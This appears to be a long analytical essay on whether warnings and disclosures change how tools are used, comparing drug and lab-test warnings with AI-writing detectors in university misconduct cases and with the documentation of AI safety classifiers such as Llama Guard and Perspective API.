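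Those falls sometimes spread to patients who were not at risk. Use of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, fell by 38.0% in Medicaid after early FDA warnings and a label change. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* suggests that this decline in prescribing may have harmed public health. For the veterans' health system, the researchers could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the system's own safety notices or national trends. Still, a warning can coincide with a large, unintended change in behaviour.

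The design of a warning may explain some of the variation. Regulators warned doctors in Scotland twice about giving antipsychotics to older people with dementia, and the evidence of an effect is much stronger for the 2004 warning than for the 2009 one. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* links this to how regulators wrote and distributed the warnings, and notes earlier evidence that warnings work better when they clearly state what prescribers should do. By that standard, "ask for drafts before you accuse a student" should work better on a detector report than "results may be inaccurate".

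Many of these studies compare prescribing before and after a warning. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that this can exaggerate a warning's effect if prescribing was already falling. For cisapride, some or all of the two-point fall could have happened without the warning.

### Removing a test from the ordering system

Hospitals have tried a stronger measure against off-label use of the faecal occult blood test, which detects traces of blood in stool. *A Case for Abandoning Inpatient Fecal Occult Blood Testing* (Brennan and Parsons, 2020) reports that the FDA has approved the test only for colorectal cancer screening, but that hospital doctors widely use it to investigate symptoms. Some foods and medicines can cause a false positive, and intermittent bleeding can cause a false negative. A patient may therefore have an unnecessary colonoscopy or wait too long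 for one they need.

Gupta, Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Eliminating In-Hospital Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, describe how Parkland, an 870-bed hospital in Dallas, dealt with this. Its staff performed 31,790 fecal occult blood tests on inpatients and emergency patients from 2011 to 2014. The researchers reviewed 400 randomly selected patients with positive results and found only two whose doctors had ordered the test for cancer screening. In a quarter of the cases they found no reason for the test, and staff had usually done it automatically after a rectal examination.

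The hospital tried education first, in early 2015. For two months, doctors received weekly announcements and emails about appropriate use. Trainees gave lectures, and specialists contacted colleagues who asked for a consultation because of a test result. Orders fell by 16%. In November 2016, the hospital removed the test from its ordering system for inpatients, and use immediately fell by 98%. At the original rate of almost 8,000 tests a year, a 16% reduction would leave about 6,700 tests and a 98% reduction fewer than 200.

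Parkland did not test the two measures separately. By the time it removed the test, its specialists had spent six months persuading other departments, and some doctors had admitted ordering the test only because they thought the specialists wanted it. The researchers had no comparison hospital, and they counted tests without measuring whether patients did better. Even so, a 98% fall straight after the change is hard to attribute to anything else.

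Warnings may work better when doctors see them while placing an order. *De-implementation of Fecal Occult Blood Testing in the Emergency Department* (2024) reports a significant reduction in emergency department testing after another hospital added an on-screen advisory to its education campaign. The hospital still later removed the test from its standard order sets. At Parkland, a few departments got around the ban by obtaining their own kits. Corewell Health prevented this in its Michigan hospitals by removing supplies from adult wards and emergency rooms when it stopped orders on October 1, 2025 (*De-Implementation of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*).

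Removal was a reasonable choice because the test had almost no legitimate use in these settings. Removing a glucose meter would be harder to justify, because it can give a critically ill patient a fast and useful reading. If universities switched off AI detectors, those that consider them useful for starting a conversation would lose that benefit, and an instructor could still paste an essay into a free detection website. A university could instead restrict one use of the score, for example by making its misconduct system reject any case with no other evidence.

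### Labels and impact cards for AI

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested how well a one-page card helps people assess an AI system, compared with a full impact assessment report. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each person used the card for one of two imaginary supermarket systems and the report for the other. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park.

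Participants then wrote an email for or against the system. The researchers scored each email from 1 to 5, with the highest scores for a clear recommendation and varied arguments based on the document. All three groups finished faster and wrote higher-scoring emails when they had the card.

This is good evidence that a shorter document makes information easier to use. However, participants could support or oppose either system, and an email could score well in either case. The experiment did not measure whether the card stopped anyone from using a system for the wrong purpose. Every group also received a document, so the experiment compares two ways of disclosing the same facts and does not show what disclosure itself achieves.

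Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, but the short version slightly reduced their trust in the AI. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, cite one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence of this. They also interviewed 16 practitioners about labels that resemble the energy ratings on washing machines. Most worked with AI and had volunteered to discuss labelling. The interviewees generally liked the labels, but said their trust would depend on who issued them.

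Trust in a tool is the wrong measure of whether its warning works, because a label should make people trust an unreliable tool less without scaring them away from a reliable one.

To test warnings on AI detectors directly, researchers would give instructors essays of known authorship. Some instructors would see no score, some a score alone, some a score with a general warning, and others a score with a specific instruction to seek more evidence. The researchers would record whether instructors opened the guidance, whether they could explain the score, and whether they accused the student. Some of the essays would need to be AI-written, because a warning that made instructors ignore every score would prevent false accusations but also let more cheating go undetected.

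Such a study needs more participants to detect a smaller effect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), researchers would need about 75 instructors in each group to detect a fall in false accusations from 33% to 14%, the difference between the two sets of COVID-19 instructions. They would need more than 7,000 in each group to detect a fall from 26% to 24%, like the one at the first cisapride site. Finding no effect in a small experiment would therefore not prove that warnings are useless.

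Results from medicine are only a rough guide to how instructors would respond to warnings. Prescribing is often routine, while a misconduct accusation is unusual enough that an instructor may stop to read the warning. Detector companies can also put a warning next to the score, whereas a drug company cannot put one in front of a doctor who is writing a prescription. Online experiments may overstate the effect of warnings, because participants know that researchers are watching them. An instructor with 200 essays to mark may stop noticing a warning that appears on every report.

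The evidence is less relevant to safety classifiers, which usually block a message without anyone reading a label. Their labels matter mainly to the developer who chooses the classifier and sets its threshold. That developer is more like a hospital committee choosing a test than a patient reading a result.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. Such a law works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people notice it, read it, understand it and use it. Most people don't want to do this for every decision. Each disclosure may be too long, and even short ones add up because people meet so many of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording can solve these problems. They also argue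 that legislators favour disclosure because it looks cheap and attracts little opposition, so it can replace regulation that would protect people better.

The drug research supports much of this. If 42% of users read a label, 90% of those understand a warning and 80% of those follow it, the warning works for only about 30% of users. These figures are illustrative, but they show how modest losses at each step compound. Catlin and Brass also warn that emphasising one risk may draw attention away from the rest of the label. In the COVID-19 trial, however, better wording more than halved the failure rate among people who had the text in front of them, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view.

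Defenders of disclosure reply that a label can protect people who never read it. A purchasing committee can reject a test with poor results, an insurer can refuse to pay for it, a competitor can challenge an exaggerated claim, and a court can hold a maker to its own statements. Mount Royal University, for example, cited Turnitin's disclaimer when it advised against relying on detector scores. In such cases, one informed reader can change what thousands of people do, so the arithmetic above no longer applies.

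Parkland supports this argument but also shows a problem with it. A few specialists persuaded a committee, and the committee's ban on the test changed practice across the hospital. But the specialists relied on published studies and the hospital's own records, and the ban came about 15 years after research had confirmed that the test was of little use for hospital patients. The test's approved purpose had not been enough to make the hospital act. If expert readers are the main audience, a label also needs the detailed error rates that a one-page card for the public would leave out.

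Expert readers also need a reason to act on what they learn. Parkland was spending about $40,000 a year on the tests, and its doctors saw patients who had unnecessary procedures or missed urgent ones. A university that buys an AI detector saves staff time, while a false accusation mostly harms the student. Unless students appeal or sue, the university may have little reason to look closely at the error rates.

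## AI-writing detectors in universities: accuracy studies and misconduct records

In February 2026, Washington State University's vice provost told instructors that the university had ended its contract for Turnitin's AI detector (Davis, 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*). Davis estimated that the tool had wrongly flagged almost 1,485 pieces of work in one term. Other universities still use the detector and have written their own guidance for it. Which choice is better depends on how often detectors flag human writing and what instructors do with a flag.

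### How a detector produces a score

Before scoring an English essay, Turnitin's software removes lists, headings, references, tables and anything that looks like code. A model then gives each remaining sentence a number between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Turnitin counts every sentence above a set threshold as AI-written, and the essay's score is the percentage of such sentences. If 10 of 40 sentences exceed the threshold, the essay scores 25%, however far they exceed it.

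Turnitin trained its model on AI text and academic writing by people. The company can't always explain why the model flagged a passage, because the result depends on many learned patterns rather than a few readable rules. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three other commercial detectors, reports that Pangram and Originality.ai also use trained classifiers. GPTZero instead measures how predictable the wording is, and whether it is equally predictable throughout.

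AI-writing detectors check whether an essay resembles AI writing and cannot trace it to its author. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) contrasts them with plagiarism checkers, which Goldbach spent a decade building. A misconduct panel can compare a copied sentence with its dated source, but a detector's result comes with no source to compare.

### What the makers state

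Turnitin's FAQ covers much of what a diagnostic package insert would.

| Subject | What Turnitin states |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Data to help educators decide, but not "the sole basis for action" |
| Suitable material | 300 to 30,000 words of prose in one of seven languages |
| False positive rate | Under 1% for documents that score above 20% |
| Basis for that rate | Tests on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT |
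| Missed AI text | A document with a score of 50% could be as much as 65% AI-written |
| Causes of false positives | Repetition, uniform structure, paraphrase that adds no new ideas |
| Short documents | A mixture of human and AI text may score as entirely AI-written |
| AI models covered | 33 named models, the newest from March 2026 |

The main omission from Turnitin's FAQ is the detector's performance for different groups of students. Turnitin says it included second-language writers in its training data to reduce bias, but it does not give a false positive rate for them. An overall rate just under 1% could mean 0.5% for nine in ten students and 5% for the rest. The FAQ also gives no sensitivity figure, though Turnitin admits that it accepts missing some AI text in return for fewer false accusations.

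Some of the secrecy has a good reason. Turnitin tests its detector against tools that disguise AI text, but does not name them because students could then choose a tool that is not on the list. The maker of a blood test can list every substance that interferes with the result without helping anyone to cheat. A labelling duty for detectors might therefore have to allow some information to be disclosed only to a regulator.

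Turnitin has also changed the product in response to errors in use. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023), the company raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words within weeks of the April 2023 launch, because longer texts gave more accurate results. It also began marking scores below 20% as less reliable and, more than a year later, hid them. Hiding the scores stops instructors from accusing students over them, even instructors who would have overlooked the mark.

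Pangram claims that its techniques achieve the lowest false positive rate in the industry (Emi, 2025, *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*). Responding to a study of documents that mixed human and AI text, Turnitin said that "no detection tool is perfect" and that the documents might not resemble real student work (Luckhurst, *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*). The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the detector company Workado, alleging that it had overstated its detector's accuracy. According to the law firm Steptoe, one leading AI company withdrew its own detector after concluding that it was not accurate enough.

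### Tests on human writing

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of that writing (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*) but were accurate on essays by native speakers. Goldbach still cited the 61% in November 2026 as evidence that detectors fail, but companies have updated or replaced the tested products since the study.

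Newer commercial detectors have done much better. For the University of Chicago working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. At a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. An older open-source detector, RoBERTa, flagged 95%. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest and received no funding from a detector company. However, their passages came from novels, news, blogs, reviews and résumés, and included no student essays. Pangram's result is also compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.2%, because the sample was only 1,992 passages.

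Epoch AI repeated the test with the detector versions on sale in June 2026 and 495 passages by 99 published writers. Pangram and GPTZero produced no false positives, while Originality.ai produced 19. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts.

Published authors and scientists may write differently from students who are still learning English. Isley and colleagues studied admissions essays, which are closer to coursework, and found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but they could check its errors against essays written before ChatGPT. Applicants to a master's program in public policy may still write better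 English than the students in the 2023 study.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 research detectors on a much larger collection of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers, each paired with a professionally edited version. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%. They tested no commercial detectors, so their results do not show how Turnitin or GPTZero would have classified these manuscripts. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents.

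| Test | Human-written material | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | 91 essays by non-native speakers | 61% across seven detectors |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | Pangram 0%, Originality.ai 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by published writers | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays from before ChatGPT | GPTZero almost none, counting only high-confidence results |
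| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts by non-native writers | 0% to 100% across 13 research detectors |

This table omits Turnitin, which many universities use. Its reported false positive rate of less than 1% comes from its own tests. Turnitin sells the detector as part of its licences to institutions, so outside researchers can't test it as easily as a product with a public interface. Do mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which could mean 2,000 false flags a year at a university that checks 100,000 essays.

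### Why the results differ

Part of the range comes from differences between detectors. The four simplest methods that Park and colleagues tested treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, but formal academic English is predictable whoever writes it. These methods flagged almost every manuscript, while Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that different language models assign to a text, flagged almost none. A finding that detectors are biased against non-native writers may therefore apply only to some products.

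After a professional corrected the English, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, and another's fell from 17% to 8%. The author and content were the same in both versions, so these detectors were reacting to style. A student who hires an editor, or whose English improves during a course, could get a different score without using AI.

A single detector's error rate also varies with the kind of text. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false flags in Epoch AI's test were on fiction. Length matters too. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre, GPTZero flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, but no résumés, which averaged 790. These thresholds make every detector look slightly better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose them using the same passages on which they measured the errors.

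Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then set each detector's threshold to meet that limit. They recommend a strict limit in education. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram detected nearly all the AI text in their collection. To set the threshold properly, a university would need a sample of its own students' human-written work, such as essays from before ChatGPT, but those are getting old.

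Strict thresholds cause detectors to miss more AI text, but how much they miss depends on how the AI produced it. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors caught nearly every passage written from a simple request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. When the AI model imitated an author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. For imitations of scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%. Pangram, which almost never flags human-written text, also missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the AI-rewritten abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, depending on the field.

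Students can also disguise AI text with "humaniser" software. In the 2025 test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram still detected most of the disguised text, while GPTZero missed about half or more. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), AI-written abstracts that researchers had disguised scored close to zero on Pangram. A student who knows how to evade detection is therefore much less likely to be caught than one who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

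This also explains why some recent studies report poor results without finding many false accusations. Hadra, Cambridge and Mesbah of Sultan Qaboos University tested detectors on 192 texts. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports that Originality.ai was right 69% of the time and Turnitin 61%, and Arab World Books' *The False Positive Epidemic* adds that accuracy on mixed human and AI texts was close to zero. Overall accuracy combines false accusations with missed AI text and wrongly classified mixtures, so it is a poor guide to the risk for an honest student, although low accuracy is a fair criticism of a detector as a way to catch cheating.

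MercoPress also reports on an October 2026 review in *Discover Education* of 90 studies published since 2020. The review found false positives, problems with language differences and large variation between detectors. These findings are consistent with the individual tests, but a review spanning six years necessarily includes many products that no longer exist in the same form. The University of Kentucky warns its staff that a detector's performance can change in much less than a semester as companies release and update AI models.

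### Washington State's hearing boards

Davis calculated the 1,485 false flags as 1% of the 148,547 pieces of work that Turnitin's detector analysed in autumn 2024, which assumes that humans wrote all of it. If AI had written 20% of the work, the same error rate would have produced about 1,190 false flags. The 1% rate is the low end of a 1–2% range that the memo attributes to Turnitin, citing another university's library guide. Davis gave no measurement from Washington State's own students.

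Vanderbilt University had made the same calculation when it switched the detector off in August 2023. As quoted in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), it estimated that the detector could have wrongly labelled 1% of 75,000 papers, or about 750, as AI-written. Those papers dated from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, so it was reasonable to treat them all as human-written.

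Instructors at Washington State have acted on detector flags alone. Between 2023 and 2025, the university's Academic Integrity Hearing Boards found the student "not responsible" in 33% of AI cases because the instructor had no evidence besides a detector result. Turnitin advises against using a detector result as the only evidence. The boards heard these cases only after the instructor had found the student responsible and the student had appealed.

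The university also forbids cases that rest on a detector alone. Whether instructors broke this rule in a third of cases depends on when it took effect. Davis wrote that the university would "continue" the policy, and a complaint in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* confirms that it existed before the cancellation. Neither document gives a start date. If the rule was in force from 2023, many instructors ignored it or had not heard of it, but if it began in 2025, most of them may have broken no university rule.

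The 33% also covers only appeals, not all accusations. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* gives a procedure in which the instructor decides whether the student is responsible, and the student then has 20 days to appeal. Students facing weak evidence have more reason to appeal, which would make the share of detector-only cases higher among appeals than among all accusations. If a student does not appeal, the instructor's finding stands, and a conduct officer discusses the violation and assigns an educational sanction. An innocent student who missed the deadline could therefore be penalized on a detector score alone and not be counted in the 33%. Davis did not give the number of cases, so the percentage could represent a handful of students or hundreds.

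The boards now publish examples of the evidence they look for, including a document history in which most of the text appears in one session, sources that do not exist, and a student who can't explain the essay's argument. No single item is supposed to be enough. This list is much more practical for instructors than a detector maker's advice to apply "human judgment", because they can check each item.

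Some faculty members objected to the cancellation. They had used scores as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work, and complained that the university was removing a tool because of a practice it already prohibited. They also asked how the university had measured the student distress that Davis gave as a reason. The Senate acknowledged that faculty generally did not rely on the detector alone, but repeated its concern about complaints from students who felt unfairly accused. Both accounts can be right, since a small minority of instructors could have brought all the cases that relied only on the detector.

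### What the court corrected at Adelphi

The professor in the Adelphi case had never seen a higher Turnitin score but did not treat it as "conclusive proof" on its own, according to court papers quoted by Newsday. He also thought the essay was too advanced for a first-year student, strayed from the course and cited works he had not assigned. By this account, he followed Turnitin's advice, but the university still made a misconduct finding against the student, which a judge later annulled.

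His original report appears to have contained less. Marber, the judge, summarizes it as giving the score of 100% and the student's remark about Grammarly. The student should have been asked which Grammarly features he had used, because Turnitin says that its detector usually ignores Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections but will probably flag text from its generative features. Marber's opinion does not record anyone asking him this.

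The two clean results from other detectors were less decisive than they may have seemed. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, GPTZero classified only 10 as AI-written. A clean result from a second detector is therefore fairly common after a flag, and it does not establish which detector is right. The university was wrong to ignore the two results, but considering them would not have settled who wrote the essay.

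Newsday reports that Adelphi called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" in its court papers. Marber did not rule on that claim. New York courts overturn a private university's disciplinary decision only if the university broke its own rules or had no rational basis, so a university could correct its procedure and still give a detector score too much weight.

The court was also a slow and expensive safeguard. The judgment came fourteen months after the accusation, and the family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs, according to EdScoop. Few students could afford to spend that much to overturn an order to attend a workshop, though one published judgment may make other universities more careful.

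### Using a score as one piece of evidence

The argument for keeping detectors is that instructors would otherwise rely on their own judgment, which is unreliable. Goldbach cites research by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE, which drew on 244 staff and 91 students and found that students could complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with AI. Instructors will therefore suspect some essays whether or not they have a detector. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge essays, about half of which were AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as human. An instructor who knows the student would probably do better, but might also be influenced by prejudices that would not affect a detector.

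A detector with very few false positives can protect a student in this situation if the instructor treats a clean result as a reason to drop a weak suspicion. Steptoe recommends that universities use detectors for screening, treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, and let students challenge the detector's reliability.

Some universities have turned the maker's limits into instructions for staff. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* advises them to consider only texts of more than 300 words and scores of at least 20%, and to be careful where a subject requires formulaic writing. The University of Southern Mississippi has a checklist for faculty who are reporting a student. It has them check whether the syllabus states the rules on AI, whether the text is between 300 and 30,000 words, and whether the student belongs to a group with a higher risk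 of a false positive. Neither document shows whether staff follow the advice.

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) rejects even this limited role. It argues that instructors who look for supporting signs after a flag are likely to find them because they already suspect the student. Comparing the essay with the student's earlier work or running a second detector would make them more confident without giving them independent evidence. This objection is serious for judgments about style but weaker for nonexistent sources, since anyone can check whether a source exists without knowing the score. A university could also ask a colleague who has not seen the score to compare the essay with earlier work.

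The same article's claim that scores cannot meet the balance-of-probabilities standard is too broad. If Pangram's error rates on scientific abstracts also applied to student essays, and AI had written 10% of the essays, more than 99% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written. But a misconduct panel usually cannot confirm those conditions for its own students.

Asking for more evidence can also move the burden of proof onto the student, as it did when Australian Catholic University demanded students' search histories. A university could present such demands as the "further scrutiny" that Turnitin recommends. Even with a warning against relying only on the score, the university's own rules have to settle who must find the other evidence and what happens to an honest student who kept no drafts.

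### Switching detectors off

Withdrawing a detector prevents misuse more reliably than warning about it, at least for the product that the university controls. Like Vanderbilt, Yale has disabled Turnitin's AI detection, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer such a tool, according to statements from the two universities quoted by Token Runner. Nine South African universities described their policies for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026). Some had stopped using detectors, one had never adopted them, and many said that a result could not be conclusive evidence. A committee at Boise State University concluded in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) that detectors added too little value to justify adopting them or using their results as evidence of misconduct.

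Universities also made these decisions for reasons other than accuracy, sometimes before they had used the detector. Davis lists Colorado State University among those that had banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases. But Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* describes a pause before the product's launch, because Turnitin had not explained how it reached its scores, instructors could not turn the scores off and the university wanted more time to prepare. Turnitin now lets administrators disable the feature. In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* reported that University College London was reviewing its use of Turnitin because of concerns about AI training, not false accusations. Counting every university that has left Turnitin would therefore overstate how many left because of errors.

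These universities have not published counts of false accusations from before and after they switched the detector off. The number could fall because instructors no longer see scores, but it might not if they turn to free detection websites. Washington State also discourages using outside detectors, warning that uploading a student's work to one may violate privacy and intellectual property rights.

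Universities can also accuse students of using AI without a detector. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student after concluding that he had used AI in an exam, because his answers did not match his earlier writing and contained ideas the class had not covered. A federal court dismissed his complaint in October 2025. According to Steptoe, he had received detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. Adelphi denied its student some of these protections, which do not depend on whether the accusation began with software.

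Davis mainly advises instructors to redesign assessments so that students do some of the work under secure conditions. That would reduce the need to work out afterwards who wrote an essay. The faculty who objected pointed out that online and writing-heavy courses can't easily move their assessments into a classroom, and that the university was encouraging staff to use AI products while giving them little help to identify unauthorised use.

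## Safety classifiers and evaluation tools: what their documents say and how they are used

A developer who needs a safety classifier usually has a model card for guidance. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has three fields under "Intended Use": the model's main purposes, its expected users and its out-of-scope uses. In the third field, the model's creator should list tasks the model does not suit, including potential misuse, and suggest a better model if there is one. These fields cover much of what a diagnostic test's package insert must state about intended use and limitations. However, model cards are mostly voluntary, and the creator can leave any field blank.

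### How often developers fill in model cards

Most developers leave some sections of their model cards, the documents that describe their models, blank. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

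| Section of the card | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more willing to describe how they built a model than where it fails. Only 8.1% of the uses sections they filled in covered misuse or out-of-scope use. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer. Typical disclaimers across all the cards were that a model was "not intended for production" or was not a clinical diagnostic tool. A disclaimer like the first may protect the developer, but it does not identify which inputs cause errors.

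Newer audits give higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 of 100 Hugging Face cards listed out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 cards belonging to popular models and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Practice may have improved since 2022, but these audits can't establish that because they used different samples and counted different things. The 18-card sample is also so small that the true share among popular models could be anywhere from about 41% to 87%.

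A filled-in section can also be nearly worthless. Liang and colleagues found that software had generated 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections from a template. A language model could just as easily write a plausible list of out-of-scope uses for a classifier that nobody had tested on any of them, and a review that only counted filled-in sections would give credit for it.

Audits that cover only model cards can wrongly record evidence as missing. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of disclosures about the ethics of code-writing models' data, found such evidence by following the links in 26 model cards to papers and other documents. Some subjects, such as the labour behind the data, remained poorly documented even with these sources included.

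An audit of documents cannot measure what users do, because a model can be misused or used as its developer intended whether or not its documentation has a limitations section. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on whether documentation affects a model's popularity. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch of 26 models, the cards made no clear difference, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. In the second batch of 16, weekly downloads rose by 29%. At best, better documentation attracted more users, but the experiment did not record what they did with the models.

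### Two safety classifiers compared

Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier that NVIDIA also distributes, has a fairly detailed model card. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is OpenAI's technical report on its two classifiers. The table gives the figures for the larger one, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
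|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Label text and images as safe or unsafe in 14 set categories | Label text according to a policy that the deployer supplies |
| Stated limits on use | Sensitive work on defamation, intellectual property or elections needs a more complex system | Not for chatting with end users |
| Languages tested | English and seven others | 14, but only in chat |
| Threshold | Not stated | Not stated |
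| Sensitivity | 69% for English text | Not stated |
| False positive rate | 11% for English text | Not stated |
| Other results | F1 score of 61% for English text | F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two test sets |

The F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, so it depends on how common harmful content is in the test set and is a poor guide to how many false alarms a deployer will see. Meta's separate error rates are more useful. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. Out of 10,000 answers, a classifier with Meta's English error rates would correctly flag 69 and wrongly flag 1,089, so only about 6% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 31 harmful answers. A deployer might accept that many wrong flags if a flag only triggers a second check, but not if it suspends a user's account.

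The sensitivity of Llama Guard 4 falls to 43% outside English. That figure is an average over seven languages as different as German and Thai, so a company with Thai customers can't tell from it how well the classifier works for them. The figures come from Meta's own test set, and Meta declined to publish comparisons with competitors because the competitors' classifiers follow different safety policies. That objection is fair, and for the same reason the two F1 scores in the table do not show that OpenAI's classifier is better.

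OpenAI is unusually clear that its classifiers are not meant to be used as chatbots. Because anyone can download them and use them that way anyway, OpenAI tested how safely they behaved in chat. A maker who followed the EU's idea of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" would do the same. But the language results, from a translated general-knowledge exam, also apply only to chat, and OpenAI points out that they do not directly measure classification in those languages. A deployer who wants to moderate posts in Yoruba therefore has evidence only about chat, the use OpenAI advises against.

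Some intended-use statements do not mention a decision. NVIDIA (2025) describes the use case for a text classifier released that year as "developers and researchers building LLMs". This identifies the user but leaves open whether a flag should block a message, alert a moderator or remove a document from training data. NVIDIA describes a later classifier more precisely, as a moderator for language model inputs and outputs, including images.

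Independent tests can fill some of the gaps. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 samples. Qwen Guard, a much smaller model than Llama Guard or the OpenAI classifier in the comparison, had the highest sensitivity, at 84%. The study treats missed harmful content as a greater risk than false alarms, which is reasonable for a children's app but debatable for a service where people discuss abuse they have suffered. One of its four datasets is RealToxicityPrompts, whose toxicity labels came from an older classifier, Google's Perspective API.

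### Perspective API: built for comments, used on language models

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites deal with abusive comments. Software sends it a piece of text and receives a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave the conversation. Conversation AI, the research project behind the tool, suggested using the scores to help moderators choose what to review, to help readers choose what to read, or to give authors feedback on a draft. It advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

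Researchers soon also needed to measure abusive output from language models. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) gives a model the beginning of a sentence from the web and uses Perspective to score the model's continuation. There was far too much text for people to read, so the paper relied on automated scoring, while acknowledging that such tools were imperfect and biased. Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

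The method spread widely. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, classified 223 papers by how they used the tool.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective itself as a toxicity detector | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

Of the 223 papers, 90 (40%) used Perspective, a tool meant for human comments, to build or grade language models. Counts like this are rare for diagnostic tests. However, this one covers only published papers, so it leaves out the websites that used Perspective for moderation. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day.

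Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that classifiers such as Perspective operate outside their "training domain and intended use case" when they score a model's output. The team still used Perspective, for consistency with earlier work, but also had people rate samples of the output. This followed the principle of the CLIA rule for off-label tests, which is to collect evidence for the new use.

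The human ratings partly supported the off-label use. Average Perspective scores and average human ratings fell together as the team applied stronger methods for reducing toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. A result like this is expected when prevalence is low, because false positives make up a larger share of high scores when a model rarely produces toxic text. A developer who kept trying to lower the score at that point would have been removing harmless text.

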